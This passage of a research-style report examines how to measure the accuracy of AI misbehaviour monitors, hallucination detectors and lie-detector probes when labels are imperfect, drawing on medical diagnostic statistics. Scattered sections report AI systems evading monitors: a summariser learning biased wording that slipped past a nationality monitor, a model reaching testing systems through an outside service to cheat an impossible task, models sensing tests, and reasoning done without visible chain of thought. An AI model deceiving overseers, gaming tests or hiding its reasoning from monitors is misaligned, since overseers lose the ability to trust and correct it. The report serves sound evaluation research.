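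Part of this gap arises because F1 depends on prevalence, and half of the HaluEval answers are hallucinations, a larger share than in the other two datasets. But the detector's precision, recall and accuracy imply that its F1 would still be only about 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.75 on TRIVIA+ if half of their answers were hallucinations. TRIVIA+ also has much longer documents, but the detector's F1 was only 0.725 on the shortest ones, those under 1,000 characters, so length can't explain most of the gap either.

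The prompted judge's score fell less, from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.694 on TRIVIA+. It was far behind the fine-tuned detector on the first benchmark and slightly ahead on the second. The fine-tuned detector had probably learned to recognise how a model writes when asked to be wrong. Anyone who compared the two only on HaluEval would have chosen the one that did slightly worse on the natural errors in TRIVIA+.

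Using natural cases instead of constructed ones reduces spectrum bias but brings back reference error. To find enough hallucinations, Chen and colleagues selected questions where one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, which may have left out subtle errors. Even after training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so each answer needed several votes.

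### When the test gives away the answer

A constructed test can be easy for reasons unrelated to the fault. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined 22 hallucination detectors on six question-and-answer datasets. They ran all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on 11 other models. In four of the datasets, including HaluEval, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one.

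A simple baseline compared the wording of answers with the reference answer, without access to the model's activations. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Differences in wording were therefore almost enough to solve HaluEval, but not the other three.

This doesn't prove that the detectors used the same differences, especially since the baseline is given the reference answer's identity. A second experiment, with Hussain and Kantarcioglu's activation probe DRIFT, is more convincing. The probe scored 0.96 on the original HaluEval, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions. Some of the drop could have other causes, such as subtler errors in the new answers, but most of the original score did not carry over.

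The other two collections don't place the answers in the prompt. On one of them, RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that every method had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, close to chance. But in their results table, a method based on how much activations vary between repeated answers scored 0.78, and a probe called PRISM scored 0.39. The rest scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

The hallucinations in RAGTruth can be detected from the text. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector, which reads the text, caught 70% of them in RAGTruth's question-answering part, with a specificity of about 91%. One possible reason the probes failed is that older GPT, Llama and Mistral models wrote the RAGTruth answers. Llama-3.3-70B was only reading them, so its activations may contain little information about the uncertainty of the model that wrote each answer.

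The results look more encouraging on the remaining collection, HaluBench, where DRIFT and an older probe, SAPLMA, both scored 0.91 and the text baseline scored 0.77. But HaluBench's labels come from a model judge, and the baseline's score means that a collection can contain wording cues even if the correct answer isn't in the prompt.

Another problem with constructed tests of misbehaviour is that recent models often suspect they are being tested. A suspicious model may behave better than it would in real use, leaving few bad cases to detect, or it may treat the whole task as role-play. Its suspicions can also mislead the monitor, as they did with Claude Mythos 5's malicious upload. Developers who tune a monitor on artificial scenarios could make this worse if remarks about simulations are common in those scenarios and usually harmless. The thyroid experiment is less exposed to this problem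 because a patient record with one sentence missing still looks ordinary.

### Making constructed cases more realistic

Matched benign cases can remove some of the clues. Researchers can pair each impossible coding task with a nearly identical one that has an honest solution, and each planted factual error with a similar edit that leaves the answer true. If the error changes "Paris" to "Lyon", the benign edit might change it to "the French capital". A detector that only notices signs of editing will flag both. The breathless patients with chronic heart problems served the same purpose in the heart failure study.

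Text-only baselines can show whether any clues remain. Hussain and Kantarcioglu mark a result as suspect if a detector's AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline's. This is a reasonable warning for activation probes, but it needs adjusting for monitors that are supposed to read text. A chain-of-thought monitor should find evidence in the reasoning, so a baseline that reads it may legitimately succeed. A better baseline for such a monitor would use only things that should be irrelevant, such as the length of the output or the wording of the task.

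A low score on constructed cases can be informative even without these precautions. Kohn and colleagues point out that if a test gives many false positives among healthy volunteers, it will do at least as badly among patients with similar-looking diseases. Likewise, a monitor that misses crude, planted cheating is unlikely to catch subtle cheating. The argument works only if the constructed cases are easier than real ones. It doesn't clearly apply to the thyroid experiment, since a small influence on a diagnosis may be harder to spot than a deliberate plan to cheat.

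Researchers can also use constructed cases to measure how the monitor performs on each kind of case, and natural cases to estimate how common each kind is. In the example with incriminating wording, the monitor clears 20% of the guilty-sounding benign transcripts and 99% of the others. A test set with equal numbers of each would give a specificity of about 60%, which is far too low. A random sample of real transcripts would show that only about 5% of benign ones sound guilty, and weighting the two rates accordingly gives the true 95%.

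Sensitivity is harder to correct in this way. The monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour with incriminating wording and 15% of misbehaviour without it. The second kind makes up 40% of all misbehaviour, so the true sensitivity is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15%, or 60%. But both monitors and reviewers tend to miss the second kind, so a team could easily underestimate how common it is. If the team put its share at 20%, it would estimate a sensitivity of 75%. Unless the team has a good estimate of that share, it is safer to report the 90% and the 15% separately.

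## The case for correcting imperfect labels with statistics

Blind reviewers make mistakes, and constructed cases may not resemble real ones, so a team can rarely get labels that are both correct and representative. Many statisticians therefore accept some error in the labels, measure it and adjust for it. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 medical articles on the problem and found seven methods that correct for a reference standard with known error rates and four that combine several imperfect references.

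### Correcting for known error rates

The standard correction assumes that the reference's errors are independent of the monitor's. It also needs the reference's sensitivity, s, and specificity, c. Let p be the true share of bad outputs. The reference labels as bad a share s of the bad outputs and 1 − c of the good ones, so

P(labelled bad) = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c) = p × (s + c − 1) + (1 − c)

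Subtracting 1 − c leaves p × (s + c − 1).

Next, look only at the flagged outputs. If they were all benign, the reference would label a share c of them benign. The actual number is lower because some flagged outputs are bad, and the reference labels only 1 − s of those benign. The shortfall, P(flag) × c − P(flag and labelled benign), equals P(flag and bad) × (s + c − 1). Dividing this by the first result cancels s + c − 1 and leaves P(flag and bad)/p, which is the monitor's sensitivity:

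monitor sensitivity = [P(flag) × c − P(flag and labelled benign)] / [P(labelled bad) − 1 + c]

For the blind reviewer of the 10,000 transcripts (s = 0.70, c = 0.99), the formula gives (610 × 0.99 − 521.1)/(238 − 100) = 82.8/138 = 60%, which is the monitor's true sensitivity. The uncorrected estimate was 37.4%. A similar formula recovers the monitor's specificity of 95%.

The correction fails badly when the monitor and the reviewer share errors:

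| Labels | Uncorrected sensitivity | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blind reviewer, independent errors | 37.4% | 60% |
| Blind reviewer, misled by the same wording as the monitor | 75.0% | 125% |
| Reviewer who copies 30% of verdicts, using the blind error rates | 70.1% | 96% |
| The same reviewer, using the actual error rates | 70.1% | 179% |
| True value | 60% | 60% |

The error rates used for the last result (s = 0.67, c = 0.978) are correct for this reviewer only as averages over all transcripts. The formula therefore assumes that the reviewer labels 2.2% of the 490 benign flagged transcripts as bad, or about 11. The reviewer actually labels 150 of them as bad, mostly by copying the monitor, and the formula counts the extra 140 or so as misbehaviour that the monitor caught.

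A team that gets an answer of 179% can tell that something is wrong. The 96% is more dangerous because it makes the monitor look excellent. A team could easily get it by measuring a reviewer's accuracy in a blind trial and then showing the same reviewer the monitor's flags in the main study.

Even weak dependence matters when faults are rare. In the earlier example, where errors are equally correlated among misbehaving and benign transcripts, the correction makes the sensitivity estimate less accurate once the correlation exceeds about 0.08. At 0.21, the correlation Hossain and colleagues measured, the uncorrected estimate is about right, and the correction raises it to 99%.

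*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested the formula in simulations. The formula worked well at moderate prevalence when errors were independent, whether the reference was better or worse than the test being evaluated. It performed poorly when errors were dependent, unless the dependence was close to zero. It could also give impossible results when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of people had the disease. At a prevalence of 1% or 2%, the average estimated sensitivity was in the trillions, presumably because the denominator was almost zero in some samples.

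The transcript example shows why low prevalence is a problem. The denominator is 238 "bad" labels minus 100 for false alarms, so a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. The corrected sensitivity is 91% if the team assumes the reviewer's specificity is 98.5% instead of 99%, and 46% if it assumes 99.5%. To measure specificity to within half a percentage point, the team would need about 1,500 transcripts it already knew were benign.

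Teams often borrow the error rates from another study, which adds another risk. One of the clinical datasets in the 2021 paper compares a cell test for precancerous changes with a biopsy, whose sensitivity (74%) and specificity (91%) came from earlier research. The cell test's estimated sensitivity was 65% without correction, 89% with it, and 50% with an alternative correction. The simulations support the 89% figure, but only if the two tests' errors are independent, which the data can't confirm.

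### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis estimates the error rates of several tests together, without treating any of them as correct. It assumes that each output belongs to one of two hidden classes, bad or good, and finds the error rates that best explain how often the tests agree and disagree.

Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight patterns of results. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are positive is

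p × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ + (1 − p) × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × (1 − c₃)

and the other patterns have similar formulas. The eight shares add up to 1, so they provide seven separate equations. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two tests would give only three equations for five unknowns. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, mention a "rule of three" for this reason. The analyst must also assume that the tests are better than chance, because swapping the names of the two classes fits the data equally well.

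This method is attractive for AI monitoring because a team can easily run a monitor and two model judges on every transcript. But it finds whatever hidden property best explains their agreement, and that property may not be misbehaviour. Suppose all three systems respond only to guilty-sounding text. In the earlier example, 620 transcripts sound guilty, of which 120 contain misbehaviour and 500 are benign. Each system flags 90% of the guilty-sounding transcripts and 1% of the rest, and the systems' errors are independent within each group.

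| | Latent class estimate | True value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prevalence of misbehaviour | 6.2% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 54.4% |
| Specificity | 99% | 94.5% |
| Predictive value | 85.6% | 16.7% |

The model fits these data perfectly, so no test of fit would reveal the mistake. Its estimates correctly measure how well each system detects guilty-sounding text. More transcripts would make the estimates more precise, and a fourth system that responded to the same wording would appear to confirm them.

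Analysts can allow for shared errors in the model, but this adds unknowns. With three tests and no restrictions on how their errors are related, there are 15 unknowns for the same seven equations. As Fanshawe and colleagues explain, the analyst must then fix some of the values or supply outside information about them. Analysts may also be unable to tell from the data which assumptions are right. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different dependence structures all fitted well but gave different estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

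Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, measured the effect of a wrong assumption. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 people, half of them infected. Each person took five tests, one resembling a bacterial culture and four resembling antibody tests. In one scenario, the antibody tests tended to miss the same infected people, while the culture's errors were independent of theirs.

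When the model wrongly assumed that all five tests had independent errors, its 95% intervals for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of the datasets, compared with 96.9% for a model that allowed for the dependence. This was the worst estimate, and it was for the one test that did not share the others' errors. Presumably, when the four antibody tests all missed an infected person, that person appeared uninfected and the culture's correct positive result appeared to be a false alarm. The same could happen if a team analysed four related model judges together with a check that runs the code. The code check might appear to raise false alarms even if it were the most trustworthy of the five.

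Latent class analysis still did better than treating the culture as perfect, which produced intervals for the antibody tests' specificity that never contained the true value. Even when the latent class model wrongly assumed independence, its intervals for specificity contained the true value 95% of the time, although its intervals for the antibody tests' sensitivity did so only 80% of the time. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure that it exists, because doing so usually reduces precision only slightly.

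In their reanalysis of data from 320 Thai patients with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection, the estimated sensitivity of culture depended on which tests were assumed to share errors. It was 61% if all tests had independent errors, 74% if the antibody tests shared errors only among uninfected patients, and 67% if they shared errors among both infected and uninfected patients. The last model fitted best. The researchers had good reason to expect the antibody tests to share errors with each other but not with the culture. With several language models, all of them may share errors.

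Machine learning researchers often combine labels from several annotators with the Dawid–Skene method of 1979, a version of latent class analysis. Hossain and colleagues point out that the Dawid–Skene method assumes independent errors, whereas model judges share training data, model families and later training methods. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that established ways of combining votes did not make up for the judges' correlated errors.

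### Composite reference standards

A composite reference standard is a fixed rule that combines the results of several tests into one verdict. For example, a study of trichomoniasis, a parasitic infection, counted patients as infected if either microscopy or culture was positive. In *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues recommend choosing the rule before the study and giving every patient the same tests. Unlike latent class analysis, a composite standard needs no statistical model, and anyone can check how each label was assigned. The rule must not include the test being evaluated.

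An "or" rule finds more cases than any single test but also combines the tests' false alarms, which is a problem when faults are rare. If a transcript counts as bad when either of the two independent blind reviewers from the earlier example says so, the labels include 91% of the misbehaviour. But more than half of the transcripts labelled bad are now benign, so the monitor's apparent sensitivity falls to about 32%, compared with 37.4% with one reviewer and 59.5% under the "and" rule.

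The combination helps only if the component tests catch each other's mistakes. Naaktgeboren and colleagues explain that adding microscopy to culture finds no new cases if it detects exactly the same infections. They suggest choosing tests that examine different aspects of the disease. For a coding agent, this would favour pairing a code test with a human review over pairing two models that read the same transcript.

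The errors of the test under evaluation can also depend on those of a component. In the typhoid example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, errors correlated with those of blood culture raised a hypothetical test's apparent sensitivity from the true 80% to 96%. The example also compares the test with a composite that counts patients as infected if they have a fever and a positive result from either blood culture or a second test.

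| Errors of the invented test | Apparent sensitivity against the composite |
|---|---:|
| Independent of both tests | 52.5% |
| Correlated with blood culture (0.4) | 53.2% |
| Correlated with the second test (0.7) | 75.4% |

Using the composite almost removes the effect of the correlation with blood culture. But its specificity is only 88%, so at 20% prevalence it counts many uninfected patients as infected, which makes the apparent sensitivity far too low. The result closest to the truth, 75.4%, comes from the strongest dependence, because the invented test repeats many of the second test's false alarms. A team that saw only this figure could not tell that two large errors had nearly cancelled.

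### Adding a small trusted sample

The methods so far need either known error rates or an assumption about which errors are independent. With a random sample of trusted labels, a team can measure the shared errors directly. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method based on this idea, which combines a small set of trusted data with many machine predictions and makes no assumptions about the model that supplies them.

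To estimate the share of bad outputs, a team has a model judge label a large set and people label a small random sample that the judge has also labelled. Then

estimate = average model label in the large set + average of (trusted label − model label) in the sample

where a label is 1 for bad and 0 for good. The second term estimates the judge's bias and removes it.

Sensitivity is a ratio, so the team can estimate two shares in this way and divide them. Suppose the judge is misled by the same wording as the monitor, as in the example where the standard correction gave 125%. It labels 238 of the 10,000 transcripts as bad, and the monitor flags 178.6 of those. People then label a random 1,000 transcripts without error. On average:

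| | Judge, all transcripts | Judge, sample | People, sample | Estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad | 2.38% | 2.38% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Flagged and bad | 1.786% | 1.786% | 1.20% | 1.20% |

The estimated sensitivity is 1.20/2.00, or 60%, which is correct. The judge's errors still depend on the monitor's as much as before, but the team can use the sample to measure how many "bad" labels on flagged transcripts are wrong instead of assuming a number.

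The result would be imprecise, because 1,000 random transcripts contain only about 20 cases of misbehaviour. If the team used the human labels alone, the 95% margin of error for sensitivity would be about 21 percentage points either way. Using the judge as well can reduce this to about 17, which is like having roughly 1,550 human labels instead of 1,000. This is a useful improvement, but much smaller than 10,000 correct labels would give.

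This requires giving the judge the right weight. *PPI++* (2023) adds a tuning parameter, λ, which multiplies every model label in the formula. With λ = 0 the team uses only the trusted labels, and with λ = 1 it uses the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate of an average remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model's labels are biased. A poor judge therefore need not make the estimate worse if it gets little weight.

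The *PPI++* paper says that its intervals always improve on those from the trusted labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this holds only for large samples, because a small sample can lead to a bad choice of λ. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between trusted and model labels is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted labels. This minimum is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.03 for 1,000. Monitor labels are yes or no, so these thresholds don't apply, but the same problem can arise when a sample contains few bad cases.

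Researchers can also plan the sample size in advance. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for the number of trusted labels a study needs, and warns that treating model labels as correct leads researchers to underestimate this number. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) applies the approach to yes-or-no classifiers, which include many monitors.

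#### When the sample comes from somewhere else

Prediction-powered inference removes the judge's bias only if the trusted sample represents the outputs in question. The team can draw the sample at random, or favour some outputs if every output has a known chance of selection and the team weights the results accordingly, as in the Begg and Greenes correction.

A ready-made test set usually doesn't qualify. Suppose half of the transcripts in a test set are bad. A judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99% labels 35.5% of them as bad, which is 14.5 percentage points too few. If 2% of real transcripts are bad, the same judge labels 2.38% of them as bad, and adding 14.5 points to correct for the measured bias gives an estimated prevalence of 16.9%.

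Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different correction for this situation, which Rogan and Gladen developed for medical screening in 1978:

prevalence = [P(labelled bad) − 1 + c] / (s + c − 1)

Here it gives (0.0238 − 0.01)/0.69, which is exactly 2%. The method assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the test set and in real use. That assumption fails if the test set contains only crude cheating that the judge easily detects.

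The Rogan–Gladen method is also less precise than *PPI++*, which makes better use of the same yes-or-no labels, according to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

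A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it assesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 percentage points. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with an s + c − 1 of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. *PPI++*, with separate trusted labels for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval (6 to 24) excluded the true difference.

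Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ widely between models. Monitor studies need the same check for flagged and unflagged outputs, because if the judge's error rates differ between these groups, its errors depend on the monitor's. The reviewer who copies 30% of the monitor's verdicts catches 79% of the flagged misbehaviour but only 49% of the unflagged misbehaviour, and clears 69.3% of the benign transcripts that were flagged but 99.3% of those that were not. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to each group with its own rates gives 120 flagged and 80 unflagged cases of misbehaviour, which yields the correct sensitivity of 60%. However, the team needs trusted labels from both groups to estimate those four rates, including enough examples of the rare misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

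#### When the trusted labels are wrong

Even a perfect random sample doesn't correct the mistakes of the people who label it. On average, prediction-powered inference recovers the result those people would have produced by labelling every output. The estimated sensitivity would be about 37% if the trusted labels came from the blind reviewer with independent errors, and about 70% if they came from the reviewer who copies 30% of the monitor's verdicts.

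Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, demonstrated this in simulations of 50,000 items. An automated classifier scored every item, and two human coders labelled a random tenth. The aim was to estimate how strongly a characteristic of the items predicted their true labels, and the correct value was 1. Methods that treated the classifier's or the coders' labels as correct underestimated this value by 0.41 to 0.85, and their 95% intervals never contained it. Combining the coders' labels did not solve the problem because both coders tended to be wrong on the same difficult items. Yet the coders' labels gave the overall prevalence to within one percentage point, so checking that figure would have been falsely reassuring.

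Their solution adds a third layer of labels. Expert adjudicators recheck some of the items the coders labelled. They can focus on items on which the coders disagree, but every item, including those on which the coders agree, must have a known chance of selection. This avoids the flaw in discrepant analysis. The adjudicators' verdicts correct the coders' labels, which then correct the classifier's.

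With this method, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 94% to 96% of simulations. Using only the adjudicators' labels was equally reliable but less precise. Adding the coders' labels reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% when those labels were reasonably good, and by almost nothing when they were poor. Chew and Williams suggest that coders label 10% to 20% of items and adjudicators recheck 10% to 25% of those. If only 2% of outputs are bad, adjudicators would recheck few bad cases at those rates.

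The adjudicators may be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for human errors with the same kind of formula that corrects for a judge's, but the formula requires knowing how often the humans are wrong, and measuring that requires still better labels. Chew and Williams accept this limit and define the true label as the one that the adjudication procedure would assign. For a chain-of-thought monitor, the adjudicators may read the same reasoning that the monitor reads. If its wording misleads both, a larger sample will make the team more confident that the monitor's sensitivity is 75% without correcting the error.

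## The case that deception has no adequate labels yet

Adjudicators can correct other people's labels only if they can tell which outputs are bad. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that nobody can yet do this for deception with enough confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. This excludes hallucinations and other false statements made without intent to mislead.

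Researchers can validate a deception detector only on cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Whether a statement is strategic deception depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and nobody can observe either directly. Biologists can usually guess what an animal wants, so they can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and in a plain conversation its only action is the statement whose honesty is in question.

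Smith and colleagues conclude that most existing test cases allow a more innocent explanation, so a high score on them doesn't show that a detector would catch a model scheming against its developers. They claim only that nobody can currently check whether it would, not that it would fail.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

A model may mislead people by reflex, as an opossum can play dead without any idea of what the predator thinks, or it may plan to, like a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications from rewards that favoured certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries would look the same whether the model had planned this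 or had simply picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people.

Experiments can help separate the two. If a dog whines at the door without needing to go out, its owner can act sceptical and see whether it gives up. Researchers can likewise change what a model can infer about the person it misleads, but each behaviour needs its own careful study.

Role-play creates another ambiguity. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. The President has heard of a possible breach and asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that they were, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, beginning "I snap to attention". By MASK's rules this is a lie, because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone,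 just as a novelist who writes a lying character isn't deceiving the reader. When they asked several models how plausible such prompts were, all but one rated most parts of MASK well below prompts from real applications. (The question itself may have made the models more suspicious.)

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to talk out of this identity. Telling Gemini to stop role-playing didn't work, though the same instruction almost always ended its MASK characters and also worked when the prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen" instead of simply stating that it was Qwen. The model seems to have been sincerely mistaken. A researcher might still label "I am Qwen" as a lie, since Gemini identifies itself correctly elsewhere. If the model was mistaken, a detector that didn't flag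 the statement would be right but would be scored as having missed a lie.

### Labels from the chain of thought

Labels based on a model's chain of thought are more reliable for deception than for honesty. Smith and colleagues agree that the label "deceptive" is rarely in doubt when a model writes that it intends to mislead the user. But the label "honest" also goes to any deception that the model never wrote down, and a monitor that reads the same reasoning is scored as correct when it misses that deception.

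Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 responses are deceptive, and the model writes out its intention to deceive in 60 of them. A chain-of-thought monitor flags 57 of those 60 and none of the other 40. An activation probe flags 48 of the 60 and 32 of the 40. Neither flags any of the 900 honest responses.

| | Chain-of-thought monitor | Activation probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| True sensitivity | 57% (57/100) | 80% (80/100) |
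| Apparent sensitivity | 95% (57/60) | 80% (48/60) |
| True predictive value | 100% (57/57) | 100% (80/80) |
| Apparent predictive value | 100% (57/57) | 60% (48/80) |

The monitor looks much better than the probe, although it catches far fewer deceptions. The 32 deceptions that the probe finds but the written reasoning doesn't reveal count as false alarms, which gives the probe an apparent false-alarm rate of 3.4% (32/940). A team that raised the probe's threshold to bring this rate below 1% would discard correct detections. Reading the reasoning more carefully wouldn't help, because it contains no evidence of these deceptions.

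In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. To be confident that a denial was a lie, they kept only responses whose reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief, for example "I do know the user is female".

They then tested four detectors. A model judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82. Two activation probes scored 0.52 and 0.65, and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions scored 0.50, which is chance. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours the judge. Every lie in the test left some trace in the reasoning, so the 0.82 is weak evidence of how well the judge would detect lies that leave none.

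However, the selection doesn't explain why the probes did badly. The same probes had scored 0.85 and 0.81 on models that were only prompted to lie. Part of the drop came from badly placed thresholds, since both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the fine-tuned models.

Cooney and colleagues also describe a circularity that would remain with any other method of verification. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a way of detecting a lie. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can catch, and these may be easier to detect than the rest.

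Smith and colleagues nevertheless considered chain-of-thought labels sound for the models of late 2025, because those models could do little complex planning without writing it down. A sophisticated deception would therefore probably have appeared in the chain of thought. This reason has since weakened. In the AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

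These results come from mathematics problems, so they don't show that models deceive people silently. But a short lie presumably takes less planning than a 40-minute problem, so a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of honesty than it was in 2025. Long schemes may still leave traces. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

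### Fine-tuned models, natural cases and generalisation

Researchers could try to create the belief themselves, as Cooney and colleagues did. Smith and colleagues were once optimistic about this but now think it mostly leaves researchers with the same problem of testing what the model believes. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, not necessarily what it believes, so a model trained to underperform unless it sees a password may have learned the behavior without the belief. Training on invented documents that describe a world where a false claim is true only sometimes implants the belief, so researchers still have to test for it.

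In a survey of seven families of fine-tuned models, Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model that other researchers had trained to treat the user as female still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues tested their own models with indirect questions, such as asking for a French translation in which word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with the other. A model could give an acceptable answer without using the belief, so these figures don't mean that the belief was absent in the remaining cases.

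Cases from real use are helpful because an agent's actions can contradict its words. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried to reach the testing systems by writing code and running it on an outside service, which set off a security alert. That is good evidence of cheating, but it doesn't show whether the model meant to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues warn that behaviour usually has more possible explanations in realistic settings than in simple tests, and that current models may not deceive strategically in realistic settings at all.

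A detector that learns from simple lies might also work on strategic ones, since machine learning often generalises this way. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody can test it without the missing cases of strategic lying, and a developer would want evidence that a detector works before pausing a deployment because of its alarms.

One proposal avoids labelling individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, and only one of them gets a lie detector. If that model wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is useful. The researchers would have to make sure that the detector wasn't just recognising players' roles, which largely determine who lies in a game such as Werewolf.

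### How studies of lie detectors assign labels

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists four ways to measure strategic deception: comparing behaviour under different incentives, reading the chain of thought, checking stated intentions against later actions, and examining the model's internals. Monitors also use chains of thought and internals, so labels from either source may be based on the same signal as the monitor.

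Many probe studies label their training data by the instruction given to the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained their probe, now a common baseline, on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. Only the instruction differed, so the probe could learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes trained this way on models' own responses in a game and found they did not rank actual lying consistently.

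*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a probe's score can depend on differences between prompts. Models played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and a lie was defined as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In the first test, the false answers followed the character's prompt and the true answers followed the ordinary one, so the prompt alone revealed the label. Most earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. When both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and the better of Cooney and colleagues' probes fell from 0.90 to 0.33. A few hardly changed, and a new probe, trained partly on prompts that demanded wrong answers, scored 0.98.

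These scores depend on the definition of a lie. If a lie is a statement that contradicts the character's beliefs, every label in the second test reverses, so the 0.33 becomes 0.67 and the 0.98 becomes 0.02. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition because users receive the same false information whichever character the model is playing. That is a sensible reason, but it is based on what they want to prevent rather than on evidence of what the model believes.

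Other benchmarks first establish the model's belief by asking the question without any pressure. In one part of Liars' Bench (2025), a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly in harmless contexts but incorrectly when the answer would supposedly help someone do harm. Cooney and colleagues checked the labels for Llama 3.3 70B using a model that doesn't refuse such questions. The check contradicted 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. Many of the official answers in the underlying question set were apparently wrong, so some of the "lies" may have been correct answers.

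Labels can also miss lies when all the facts are in the prompt. In another MASK case, a church's assistant knows that the building has rodents, and a visitor asks whether the staff are aware of any. The assistant admits that they are, but makes up claims that the rodents stay away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company is dealing with them. MASK labels the reply honest because it checks only whether the assistant lied about the staff's awareness. A model judge that read the whole transcript called the reply deceptive, and Smith and colleagues often agreed with the judge in such cases. But they point out that if researchers used the judge's verdicts as labels, the judge would score 100% by definition.

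Some studies do rely on judgments of the text. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts labelled each of 600 responses. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes against judgments of whether an agent had falsified something. The agent was a Gemini model, but the probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed Gemini's transcripts. The probes could therefore detect only what the transcripts conveyed to GLM, not what Gemini believed. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected only 56.8% of the falsifying transcripts at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%.

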